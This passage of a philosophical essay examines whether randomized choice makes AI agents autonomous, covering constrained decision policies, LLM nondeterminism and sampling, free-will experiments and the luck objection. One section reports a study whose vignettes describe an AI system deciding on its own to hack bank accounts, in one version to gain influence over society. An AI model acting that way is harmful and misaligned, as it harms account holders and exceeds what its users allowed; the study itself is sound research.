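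The amount of randomness needed depends on the number of limits. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on its long-run average costs never needs to choose at random in more than K states, if the numbers of states and actions are finite and some technical conditions hold. *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González-Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) similarly shows that an agent with K such limits can do as well as possible by mixing at most K + 1 deterministic policies. The company in the example has set one limit, and its best policy mixes two deterministic ones, "always express" and "always standard".

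This is a problem for the view that variation on the same input is a sign of autonomy. Without the limit, the agent would choose express every time. It varies its choice only because the company has tightened its control over delivery costs. Cummings could reply, as with the coin-flipping thermostat, that her definition also requires reasoning under uncertainty, but then the variation again adds nothing to the definition.

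Even here the agent could avoid choosing at random. If it can remember what it did last time, it could alternate between express and standard orders, which also earns 7 at an average cost of 2. Alternatively, its surroundings may supply the randomness. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, show that an optimal deterministic policy exists despite the limits if the starting situation and the changes from one situation to the next are "atomless", meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. Roughly, the agent can use an irrelevant detail of its situation in place of a coin flip. For example, it might choose express whenever the request for paper arrives in the first half of any given second.

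Some limits give the agent no reason to choose at random. The list of approved suppliers and a spending cap on each order only remove some actions, and the agent can choose the best of those that remain. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) proves that deterministic policies also stay optimal under one kind of limit on an agent's resources. The delivery limit is different because it applies to an average, so the agent can make up for an expensive order with a cheap one.

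Engineers often avoid randomness even when it would be optimal. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose passengers would not want it to change lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known, but the paper presents a fast method for approximating it.

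Removing randomness from a policy can lower its reward, by more in some cases than in others. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that people who work on medical decisions may prefer a deterministic policy to a slightly better random one. In one of its test problems, the deterministic policy came within 1 per cent of the random policy's reward from at least 80 per cent of starting points, but deterministic policies did substantially worse in some other cases.

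### Randomness in language models

Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers varied because the load on the server varied. The chips added no randomness, since they give exactly the same result each time they repeat the same matrix multiplication on the same data.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips also affect the output. The effect is especially large in models that reason at length, because a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

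Removing this variation makes a model slower. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, reports that speed falls by roughly a third and that hosted services still do not guarantee identical answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a method with less overhead that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. The paper concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem". This supports the first premise of the seed-substitution argument, at least for anyone who controls the server.

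Although language models choose their words at random, they are bad at choosing actions with stated probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to draw a value from a given distribution and compared the results with that distribution. The models could describe the distributions correctly but failed to draw from them. Qwen3 models picked 42 every time they had to pick a number between 1 and 100 without reasoning first. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem.

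Training may be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues compared the probabilities that two versions of OLMo 3 assigned to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for a random one. The version trained to reason assigned 69 per cent to the digit 3, while the base version assigned it 13 per cent, much closer to the 10 per cent that a uniform choice requires.

Gu and colleagues also tested models on a game like matching pennies. A security agent inspects one of four servers, and an attacker who has studied the agent's habits attacks one of them. If the agent inspects each server a quarter of the time, the attacker succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and no other policy gives the attacker a lower success rate. The models were instructed to give each server an equal chance of inspection. Over 1,024 requests, three Gemini models inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker would have succeeded between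 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

The models did much better when the request included a random number between 0 and 1. The larger ones divided the range into intervals and chose the answer whose interval contained the number, as the purchasing agent does with *u*. Letting models write and run their own code was less reliable. The program that ran the code seems to have started from the same seed each time, so the "random" results repeated until the instructions included setting a new seed, for example from the current time. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a separate sampling tool that keeps its state between requests.

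If the purchasing agent is a language model, the company may have to use a separate tool to supply the random number *u* to get the 73 and 27 per cent split it wants. The model would score the suppliers. If drawing at random made the agent autonomous, the company could make it autonomous by connecting it to a random number generator.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defends variability in language models' answers against attempts to remove it. It argues that a model represents a distribution of answers, and that a single fixed answer hides most of what the model can do. It reports that tests based on one deterministic answer overstate a model's reliability when users phrase the same request differently. Such tests also miss some abilities that appear in larger models when testers sample many answers. Methods that generate several lines of reasoning and compare them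 become less accurate without sampling.

The argument about safety is the most persuasive. If a model gives a dangerous answer only occasionally, a tester who looks at just its most likely answer may never see the dangerous one. The tester has to sample many answers, just as it takes many runs to catch a driverless car failure that happens once in a thousand.

These are good reasons to look at many answers, but not to prefer true randomness to a stored seed. The tester could use the seeds 1 to 500 and get the same variety, and a colleague could then repeat the test exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output every time from a stable distribution of outputs, and they want the second. A sampler with recorded seeds can provide both. The software from Thinking Machines also allows this, since it removes accidental variation in the arithmetic but still lets users sample.

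The findings of Joshi and colleagues matter more for an agent that has lost all its variety, like the purchasing agent with *u* fixed at 0.5. Such an agent may make worse decisions because it can no longer try several lines of reasoning. It would be less competent, but the company would have no more authority over its goals and budget than before.

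## Why unpredictable behaviour looks freely chosen

Suppose three people try to guess the purchasing agent's next order. A sales representative at supplier B knows only that there are two approved suppliers, so she guesses at random and is right half the time. A buyer at the company has seen the agent's scores and knows that it chooses A with a probability of 0.731, so he always guesses A and is right about 73 per cent of the time. An engineer who also has the random seed is right every time. The agent is the same in all three cases, so its unpredictability depends on what the observer knows.

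Processes that use no random numbers can also be unpredictable. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022, and the numbers never settle into a repeating pattern, although each follows exactly from the one before. A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so someone who knows the starting number only to within a millionth cannot forecast much beyond twenty steps. Mathematicians call such processes chaotic. In Turing's physical example, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

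A pseudorandom generator with a hidden seed is unpredictable because observers don't know the seed. They could know it exactly, unlike an electron's position, which nobody can measure exactly. If the generator is good, even a long record of past draws barely helps an observer without the seed predict the next one.

Turing also noticed that this kind of ignorance affects how people judge a machine. In a 1948 report quoted by the philosopher Proudfoot, he wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to follow no plan. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not. Psychologists have since tested whether something similar happens with free choice.

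### Ebert and Wegner's experiments

In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) recruited 249 people from a Harvard study pool for an online task. On each of 100 trials, the letter P or Q appeared and the participant had to press that key. For some participants the two letters alternated, and for the others the computer picked each letter at random. Some people in each group also saw a phrase such as "I'll press P" just before the prompt, so that they would think of the action before performing it.

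Participants then rated four statements about how freely they had chosen the keys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.81 after the random sequence and 3.41 after the alternating one, although the computer had dictated every key press in both. The difference did not depend on whether participants believed in free will.

The wording of the statements may explain part of this difference. Agreeing that each key press was the "unavoidable product of prior events" counted against free choice. But in the alternating sequence every letter followed from the one before, so a participant could agree just because she had noticed the pattern. Two other statements were more directly about choosing freely and having no choice. The random group scored higher on these too, but the difference was not statistically significant among people who saw the preview phrase or among those who did not.

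In Experiment 2a, Ebert and Wegner asked 299 people recruited online to imagine that scientists had found life on another planet. The participants watched videos of "aliens", small coloured triangles that moved forward, turned and rested. A repetitive alien performed the same sequence of nine actions seven times. A random alien performed the same nine actions in a newly shuffled order each time, so both kinds moved, turned and rested equally often. Neither kind pursued a visible goal.

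Participants gave the random alien 3.36 out of 5 for free choice and the repetitive one 2.76. They also rated the random alien as more thoughtful about its behaviour, but not as significantly more alive, intelligent or competent.

Ebert and Wegner accept that this was not necessarily a mistake. The participants did not know what produced the movements, so for all they could tell, the varied ones came from free choice. In Experiment 2b, with 103 participants, the researchers therefore made the surroundings visibly limit the movement. Participants learned that the aliens travelled only on flat ground, which appeared as a white path across a darker background. From the start, they could see the whole path, which covered exactly the places the alien would visit. They still rated the random alien as freer, by 3.26 to 2.67, almost the same gap as before.

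The white path, like the purchasing agent's list of approved suppliers, is an outside limit within which the agent varies its behaviour. The experiment suggests that seeing such a limit does little to weaken the impression of freedom that variation creates. It doesn't quite prove the participants wrong, because the path determined where the alien could go but not when it would turn or rest, and participants could suppose that the alien chose the timing. Experiment 1 is a clearer case of a mistake, because everyone in it knew that the screen showed them which key to press.

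Participants did not always assign more responsibility to the alien that seemed freer. In Experiment 2a, they held the random alien more responsible than the repetitive one for any harm it might do (3.24 versus 2.82), but when the path was visible, the scores were nearly equal (3.03 versus 3.00).

Ebert and Wegner describe their effects as modest and do not claim that randomness is necessary or sufficient for behaviour to look free. They think a random action has to make sense in context to look free, as when someone chooses between two similarly attractive options. The purchasing agent's choice between two approved suppliers meets that condition, but a random order for 400 staplers would probably look like a malfunction.

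### Gadgets and robots

One explanation for these results is that people think of a thing as having a mind when they want to understand it and cannot predict it. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this in six studies. In one of them, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. Participants rated the extent to which each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

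This comparison changed the owner's control as well as the gadget's predictability. The predictable Clocky did what its owner had programmed it to do, while the unpredictable one did not. Participants rated their control at 5.11 for the predictable Clocky and 2.85 for the unpredictable one. The result therefore fits equally well with the idea that people respond to randomness and the idea that they respond to who is in charge.

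A study of 55 museum visitors avoids this problem. Each visitor typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo, whose answers came in random order and had nothing to do with the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, while others got eight of one and two of the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the robot's humanlike mental qualities at 1.87 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when most were yes, and 1.26 when most were no. In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the evenly split robot and the one that mostly answered no was statistically significant. All three scores are close to the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability made visitors slightly less sure that the robot had no mind but fell far short of convincing them that it had one.

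Waytz and colleagues also showed 63 people the same videos of a household robot, stopping each one before the robot finished what it was doing. Some participants had to predict what it would do next, earning a dollar for each correct answer. They rated the robot's mental qualities at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 among people who only watched. Because both groups saw the same videos, the robot's behaviour cannot explain the difference. In a further study, people who had to describe things such as a dog or an alarm clock in human terms felt more able to understand and predict them than people who had to describe them objectively. People may therefore attribute a mind to a machine as a way of coping with not knowing what it will do.

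Movement that looks self-directed is probably a stronger cue than randomness. In *Beyond the Courtroom*, Machery, Kneer and colleagues showed 782 people a 12-second animation in which a mouse tries to open a door to reach some cheese. A marble then enters and either opens the door or blocks it. In half of the versions the marble rolled as a real marble would, and in the others it moved by itself, stopped and started, and reacted to the mouse. People were much more inclined to say that the self-moving marble acted of its own free will. The difference in movement accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in their answers once other factors were set aside, compared with 11 per cent for the difference between random and repetitive aliens in Experiment 2a. The gap is large, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

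The self-moving marble's movements fitted what the mouse was doing, so they were not random. A statistical analysis by Machery and colleagues suggests that people saw the marble as free largely because they thought it had beliefs and desires, and that their opinions about whether its path was physically determined made no significant difference. If so, the random aliens may have looked free because varied movement suggests a mind that is deciding, rather than because people value indeterminism as such.

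Small variations in timing can also make a machine harder to tell from a person. *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) describes an experiment in which pairs of people each sat beside a humanoid robot called iCub and shared a button-pressing task with it. Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled the robot from another room, and sometimes a program did. Ciardo told IIT, the group's Italian research institute, that they had programmed the robot by slightly varying the average human response profile. The program's response times fell within the human range but were not distributed like a person's.

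Participants recognised a human controller more often than expected by chance. When the program was in control, they guessed correctly only about half the time after 100 trials, according to the news site Inverse. This is evidence about whether the robot seemed human, which is different from whether it seemed free. The robot also varied the timing of its button presses, not its choice of action. A purchasing agent that always bought from A but took between two and four seconds to do so would vary in the same way.

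How people respond to a machine can depend on what they are told about it as well as what it does. The review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* describes an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues in which people worked next to a robot on a similar task. Some were told that the robot was an intelligent, active agent, and others that it was a passive machine acting deterministically. Only the first group showed a pattern in their reaction times that researchers take as a sign of keeping a partner's actions in mind. Describing the robot as deterministic may have contributed to this difference, but so may describing it as passive.

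### Who people think caused the harm

Unlike these experiments, the one reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* varied how much a machine decided for itself. About 160 participants each read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the system decides to hack. In the third, the system also chooses the goal, which is to gain more influence over society, and concludes that it needs money. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the system and the user had each caused the losses.

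| | User sets goal and means | User sets goal, system picks means | System picks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 62.2 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| User | 82.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |

The system's rating rose by 17 points when it picked the means, and the user's fell by 31. Letting the system pick the goal as well made no significant difference. Chance played no part in any version, so people can see a machine as a more independent cause even when nothing suggests it acts at random. The finding about goals also fits poorly with the governance criterion, at least as an account of how people ordinarily judge, because that criterion gives great weight to who sets the goal. Perhaps choosing to rob a bank already seemed so bad that the reason for it had no further effect on the ratings.

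Participants judged a person who obeyed an order differently from an AI system that did. In a follow-up study, an AI system told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed. Participants rated the person as the greater cause, although in the original story they had given the obeying AI system the lower rating. The researchers suggest that people think a human could have refused, whereas an AI system that carries out an order seems to have little autonomy.

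### When variability is good evidence

These findings help explain why the probabilistic criterion is attractive. Under Cummings's 2017 definition, an autonomous system may behave differently given the same input, and people tend to see more freedom and more mind in things that behave that way. No one has shown that engineers adopt the criterion for this reason, and a definition can be right even if people like it for a bad reason. But the key-press experiment suggests that the feeling of freedom can grow with randomness while the amount of actual choice stays the same. The fact that a varying machine seems more autonomous is therefore weak evidence for the criterion.

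Observers' judgements that a system is free would carry more weight if being free depended partly on how observers respond. Proudfoot attributes such a view to Turing and regards it as a new form of compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything. On the simplest version, the purchasing agent would be free for the sales representative and unfree for the engineer, and publishing the seed would end its freedom altogether. Another version would let an average observer decide. Proudfoot thinks Turing did this for intelligence by relying on a questioner who is not an expert on machines. This approach gives a single answer, but only by excluding the people who know how the machine works.

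A better defence of the ordinary reaction is that variability can be fair evidence of agency when an observer knows little else. Suppose someone watches a small object cross a courtyard and thinks it equally likely to be a beetle or a wind-up toy. On a second crossing, a beetle would change its route nine times out of ten, and a toy once in ten. If she sees the route change, she should put the chance of a beetle at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent.

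The conclusion depends on which alternatives she considers. If the object could just as easily have been a dry leaf in the wind, which never takes the same route twice, the chance that it is a beetle is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 1), or 45 per cent. A leaf is then the most likely explanation, at 50 per cent. Variation is good evidence that the object is not clockwork, but it cannot distinguish an agent from something blown by the wind. To do that, she could put a stone in the way and see whether the object goes round it and carries on towards the same crack in the wall.

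The sales representative can test the purchasing agent in a similar way. If it moves its orders to supplier B whenever supplier A raises its prices, she has evidence that it is pursuing a goal, though not that the goal is its own. If it switches between A and B while every figure stays the same, she may suspect a reason she cannot see. Once she learns that a random number picks the supplier, she no longer needs to assume a hidden reason, because a program that drew names at random with the same odds would switch just as often.

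## Whether chance can add to an agent's control over its choices

The random draw explains why the purchasing agent buys from A one day and from B the next, but this leaves open whether the draw gives the agent any control over its orders that it would otherwise lack. Libertarians about free will think people need to make some undetermined choices, because nothing would be up to us if earlier events determined everything we do. Their critics answer that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck, and that luck takes control away.

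### The luck objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a common version of the objection, using the example of someone who decides to steal. It has five steps:

1. If her decision was undetermined, she could have decided not to steal even though everything about her and the world was exactly the same up to that moment.
2. Nothing about her before the decision therefore accounts for her deciding to steal rather than not to.
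3. If nothing about her accounts for this difference, the difference is a matter of luck.
4. Nobody is responsible for a decision if only luck separates it from the opposite decision.
5. Therefore she is not responsible for deciding to steal.

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates the problem by comparing two possible worlds. Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, and a gambler offers him 50 dollars to wait until 12:02. Bob thinks he ought to toss it on time, but at noon he decides to wait. If his decision was undetermined, there is another possible world, with the same past and laws of nature, in which Bob decides at noon to keep his word. The two Bobs have had the same upbringing, thoughts and temptations, so the difference between their decisions seems to be just luck. Mele uses this challenge against several leading libertarian theories, and *Free Will and Luck*,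 a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds the challenge convincing. Mele does not conclude that undetermined choices are never free.

Peter van Inwagen imagines that Alice decides to lie. God then resets the universe to just before her decision and lets it run again, thousands of times. If the decision is undetermined, Alice will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* illustrates this with 35 lies after 100 replays, 326 after 1,000 and 3,076 after 10,000. An observer would conclude that Alice has roughly a 30 per cent chance of lying each time, including the first. Van Inwagen infers that her lie was a matter of chance, like the toss of a biased coin, and so was not up to her.

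A later example in *The Powers of Rational Beings* (van Inwagen, 2009) puts the chance inside the brain. A pulse is about to reach a fork in one of Jane's neural pathways. She will confess to a lie if it goes left and keep silent if it goes right. If nothing determines which way the pulse goes, Jane cannot make it go left, because then something would have determined its path.

An engineer can replay the purchasing agent's decision by saving its state just before an order, then restoring that state 10,000 times with a fresh random number each time. The agent's policy gives A a probability of 0.731, so the agent will almost certainly buy from A between 7,170 and 7,450 times. Only the random number differs between replays, and the agent does nothing to affect it.

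### Where libertarians resist

Laura Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen's argument conflates two meanings of "chance", which Shabo sets out in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*. In the first sense, an event is a matter of chance if its probability was less than 1. Every undetermined choice is a matter of chance in this sense, but that does not obviously make it unfree. In the second sense, an event is a matter of chance if it happens unpredictably and without purpose. Such events are arguably unfree, but a person can make an undetermined choice on purpose and for a reason.

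Another reply denies step 2. The thief's desire for money made the theft more probable and helped to cause it. If she had decided not to steal, her desire to act rightly would have explained that decision in the same way. The purchasing agent's orders have a similar explanation, since both suppliers have merits and A has more of them. But the scores are the same whichever supplier the agent picks. They explain why A gets most of the orders over a year, but they do not seem to explain why A rather than B got today's order.

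Shabo defends van Inwagen's conclusion without using the word "chance". He imagines a machine called the Randomizer, which uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one. Clara, who turns the key, controls whether a lamp lights, but nobody controls which. Scientists have also hidden a smaller device in her head that, when it works, scrambles her neural signals so that she is equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave the same odds. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain how her undetermined decision differs relevantly from an openly randomised outcome.

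A libertarian might answer that Clara weighs reasons in one case and receives a jolt in the other. That answer may work for Clara, but the purchasing agent finishes weighing reasons before the draw, and the draw is openly randomised, like the colour of the lamp.

Buchak challenges an earlier step in the replay argument. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which says roughly that an outcome's share of a long series of independent trials will probably be close to its probability. The law applies only if the outcome has a fixed probability, which is what the replays were supposed to establish. Without this assumption, Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11.

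Someone can therefore believe that a free act can be undetermined but cannot have a fixed chance beforehand. The purchasing agent's orders do not fit this description, because they have fixed chances if its random numbers come from radioactive decay and are determined if the numbers come from a stored seed. On this version of libertarianism, drawing actions from a stochastic policy would count against an agent's freedom. *A New Role for Rollbacks* argues for a related claim about people, that free will is impossible if objective probabilities govern every state of the world.

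### Kane's reply

Robert Kane has spent decades trying to show how an undetermined choice could still be a person's own. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane supposes that each motive corresponds to a network of neurons, and that interference between the two networks leaves it undetermined which will reach the threshold for a choice.

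Kane argues that people can be responsible for an outcome even if chance might have prevented it. A husband arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her glass table, intending to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves might weaken the blow, but if the table breaks, he cannot excuse himself by blaming chance. Kane thinks the businesswoman is trying to make both choices at once, and each effort hinders the other. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses.

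In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) also responds to cases like Jane's. He argues that nobody controls individual neurons, even when swinging an arm. People need "macro-control", which is control over a process that involves many neurons and can reach its goal even if some of them misfire. Kane concedes that indeterminism reduces a person's control over what she is trying to do, but denies that it reduces her responsibility when she succeeds. On his view, three assassins with a 50, 80 and 100 per cent chance of hitting their targets are equally guilty if all three hit.

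On Kane's account, chance reduces the businesswoman's control over each of her two efforts but makes it possible for her to go either way willingly. She has that possibility only because she wants both outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems for this account. First, it does not seem rational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. Second, the husband is responsible for the broken table because he freely tried to break it, so the businesswoman's efforts can make her choice free only if those efforts are also free. Kane replies that earlier free choices shaped the character behind her efforts, but this leaves her first free choices unexplained. Mele suggests that these early choices matter less, because a small child has only slight responsibility for anything. As people grow up, their actions affect how likely they are to act well or badly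 later, and their responsibility increases. Fiorello (2025), a doctoral thesis, builds on Kane's account in another attempt to answer the luck objection.

The purchasing agent differs from the businesswoman because its random number comes from a generator, not from an effort to buy from B. An engineer could build something closer to Kane's picture, with one process that favours cheap suppliers, another that favours fast ones, and noise from each disturbing the other. Kane would still ask where these motives came from, because he thinks people have free will only if they helped form their own purposes through earlier undetermined choices. The company gave this agent both of its purposes.

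### Necessary but not sufficient

Kane writes that "Chance after all is not freedom", and other libertarians agree. Buchak points out that if a coin toss will settle what someone does, her action is no more up to her than if it were already settled.

Indeterminism is supposed to provide an opportunity. *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism* (2015) describes it as a condition that "makes room" for free agency. Kane and others say that it allows a person to exercise her control in either of two ways, rather than the only one available in a deterministic world. Van Inwagen imagines a man who is deciding whether to leave a room and does not know that the door is locked. Unlocking the door would give him a second option but would not determine whether he leaves.

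Libertarians disagree about what else free will requires. Some say the agent herself must cause her choice, and that this is different from an event in her brain causing it. Van Inwagen says he does not understand this kind of causation, and that using it to account for free will would explain one mystery by another. He still believes people have free will.

None of these views supports the probabilistic criterion. If free will requires indeterminism, it does not follow that everything undetermined has free will. A radium atom decays at an undetermined moment, but nobody thinks it decides when. Even a libertarian who believed that physical chance was essential to autonomy would need to find more in the purchasing agent than a random draw before calling it autonomous.

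### Using chance to find options

Chance may be more useful earlier in a decision. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, described such a model in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978). First, a partly random process brings considerations to a person's mind. She then rejects the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest and decides. She still decides by reasoning, even though chance affects which considerations she has to reason about.

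Mele later developed a fuller model of this kind, in which chance may affect which of a person's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates. He limits the role of chance to beliefs whose coming to mind she would not control even in a deterministic world, so she loses little or no control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, many libertarians will find this too weak. If it is not up to her which beliefs come to mind, and those beliefs determine her decision, most of these libertarians would say that the decision is not up to her either.

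The model does show how an agent can benefit from chance without leaving its decision to chance. Suppose the purchasing agent has to divide a month of orders between suppliers, days and pack sizes, and there are thousands of ways to do it. It could generate plans at random, compute the cost of each and choose the cheapest. The probability that at least one of *n* random plans is among the best 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 plans and 95 per cent for 60. A bad plan does almost no harm, because the agent discards it.

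Unlike the planning agent, which draws first, the agent that chooses between suppliers A and B evaluates them before it draws, so nothing in it can correct the draw. Even the planning agent does not need physical chance, since a stored seed would give it an equally good range of plans, as in the seed-substitution argument.

### Spontaneous behaviour in flies

Some biologists think that animals use chance in roughly this way. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye and colleagues attached fruit flies to an instrument that measured their attempts to turn left or right as they beat their wings. Some of the flies were surrounded by a plain white screen, so nothing they saw could prompt a turn or show them its effect. If a fly's brain only converts stimuli into responses, any variation in its turning in such constant surroundings should look like random noise.

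The flies kept making sudden turns, which tended to come in clusters separated by occasional long gaps. This timing did not look like simple noise, and the same pattern appears in the movements of other animals searching for food. A statistical test based on forecasting suggested that the turns came from a nonlinear process in the brain, in which small differences can grow into large ones.

This is good evidence that the flies' variability came from inside them and was structured. It does not show that their turns were undetermined, since the process could have been chaotic but deterministic. The experiment also measured turning in flies that had nothing to turn towards, so it shows how a fly might generate options but not how it selects among them.

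Martin Heisenberg, in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* (2009), gives an example that combines chance with selection. The bacterium *E. coli* swims forward, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Its receptors make it tumble less often when conditions are improving, so it gradually finds its way to food. Heisenberg thinks animals can act freely in the sense that they start actions themselves instead of only reacting to stimuli.

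Brembs, who took part in the fly experiment, went further in *Towards a Scientific Concept of Free Will as a Biological Trait* (2011), arguing that evolution favoured animals whose behaviour varies, partly because predators can exploit prey that always escape in the same way. He describes free will as a biological trait that comes in degrees, combines chance with lawful control, and does not depend on an immaterial mind.

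*E. coli* shows how a simple mechanism can put random movement to use. If that were enough for free will, the bacterium would have some free will. Brembs can accept that it has a very small amount, since he treats free will as a matter of degree. But using randomness this way is not enough for autonomy in the sense of self-governance, because a bacterium does not adopt or reject the goal of finding food.

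### An agent that controls its own randomness

An artificial agent would have some control over its use of chance if it could tell when chance was useful. The purchasing agent has no opponent to outwit, but it might raise the probability of a trial order from B as its information about B gets older. It would then be adjusting the odds to suit its aims instead of using a temperature someone else had set.

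The agent might also inspect each draw before acting on it. If B cannot deliver before the paper runs out, the agent should reject a draw that picks B. But in matching pennies, a player who tosses again whenever she dislikes the result will soon favour one side, and her opponent can exploit that. To control randomness, an agent therefore sometimes has to commit to the result in advance.

In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) proposes a more demanding kind of control for people, based on recursive decisions, which change the decision-maker's own motives. For example, someone who keeps giving in to a temptation might decide to change what she cares about, and so change how likely she is to give in next time. Carstensen argues that such decisions give people an important kind of control over their own internal randomness, although some luck remains. He concludes that free will comes in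 degrees.

An agent could do something similar by changing the weights it gives to price and speed after reviewing a year of orders. But it would need a standard for deciding which weights are better. If the company has told it to minimise costs, the agent controls its randomness as a means to the company's end. This would improve its agency, but would not obviously make it more self-governing. A deterministic agent could revise its weights in the same way, so this ability does not come from chance.

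### Keshet's argument about language models

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on "something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium". Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not choose, however varied their answers are. His main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
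2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, lack both of these capacities.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

In philosophy, *intentionality* is the way a thought is about something. It is intrinsic if the thought has meaning for the thinker, and derived if the meaning depends on someone else's interpretation. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has merely malfunctioned, because its reading has meaning only for people.

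None of the five steps refers to sampling. Keshet claims separately that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". A model that gives two answers to the same prompt has drawn twice from a distribution, but it need not have considered the alternatives or committed itself to either. This claim agrees with the luck objection and with what libertarians say about chance. The rest of his case does not depend on it, because his reasons for denying the model intentionality and commitment would be the same if a developer removed sampling by setting the model to always choose the most probable next piece of text.

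Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, can accept that drawing a word is not choosing. Their best reply is that the choice may lie in the process that produces the probabilities, just as Kane's businesswoman chooses through a large process rather than by steering single neurons. Keshet answers compatibilists by saying that statistical correlations, rather than responsiveness to reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But a process can be statistical in its details and still respond to reasons. On the influential compatibilist account described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an action is free if it comes from mechanisms that can track reasons and change behaviour accordingly. Finding out how well a model does this would require testing it, for example by changing the reasons in its prompt and checking whether its decisions change appropriately.

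Keshet also writes that training does not involve sampling. This is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. But developers of reasoning models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. Chance produces the candidates and a test selects among them, much as in the two-stage model. A model's probabilities can therefore reflect what has worked as well as which words tend to follow others. This does not refute Keshet, because people design the test.

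Keshet's claim about intrinsic intentionality draws on two well-known arguments. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could acquire meaning if they were connected only to other symbols. Keshet extends these arguments to models that process images and sound, citing studies in which the models make little use of the images or sound and rely on associations between words.

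A functionalist can ask what makes a human thought meaningful to the person who has it. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. If so, it could depend on how a state is connected to the world, to other states and to action, and a machine might have the same connections. Keshet replies that equivalent inputs and outputs do not show that a system's states mean anything to it. That is a good reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. The absence of meaning from the training objective does not settle the matter either, because natural selection favoured reproduction and still produced creatures whose thoughts mean something to them. The studies of images and sound are better evidence, but they show that certain models are weakly connected to the world, not that such a connection is impossible.

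Keshet's third claim is that a model cannot make a commitment. It may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, but it cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. A person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she has failed, and admit or disown what she did.

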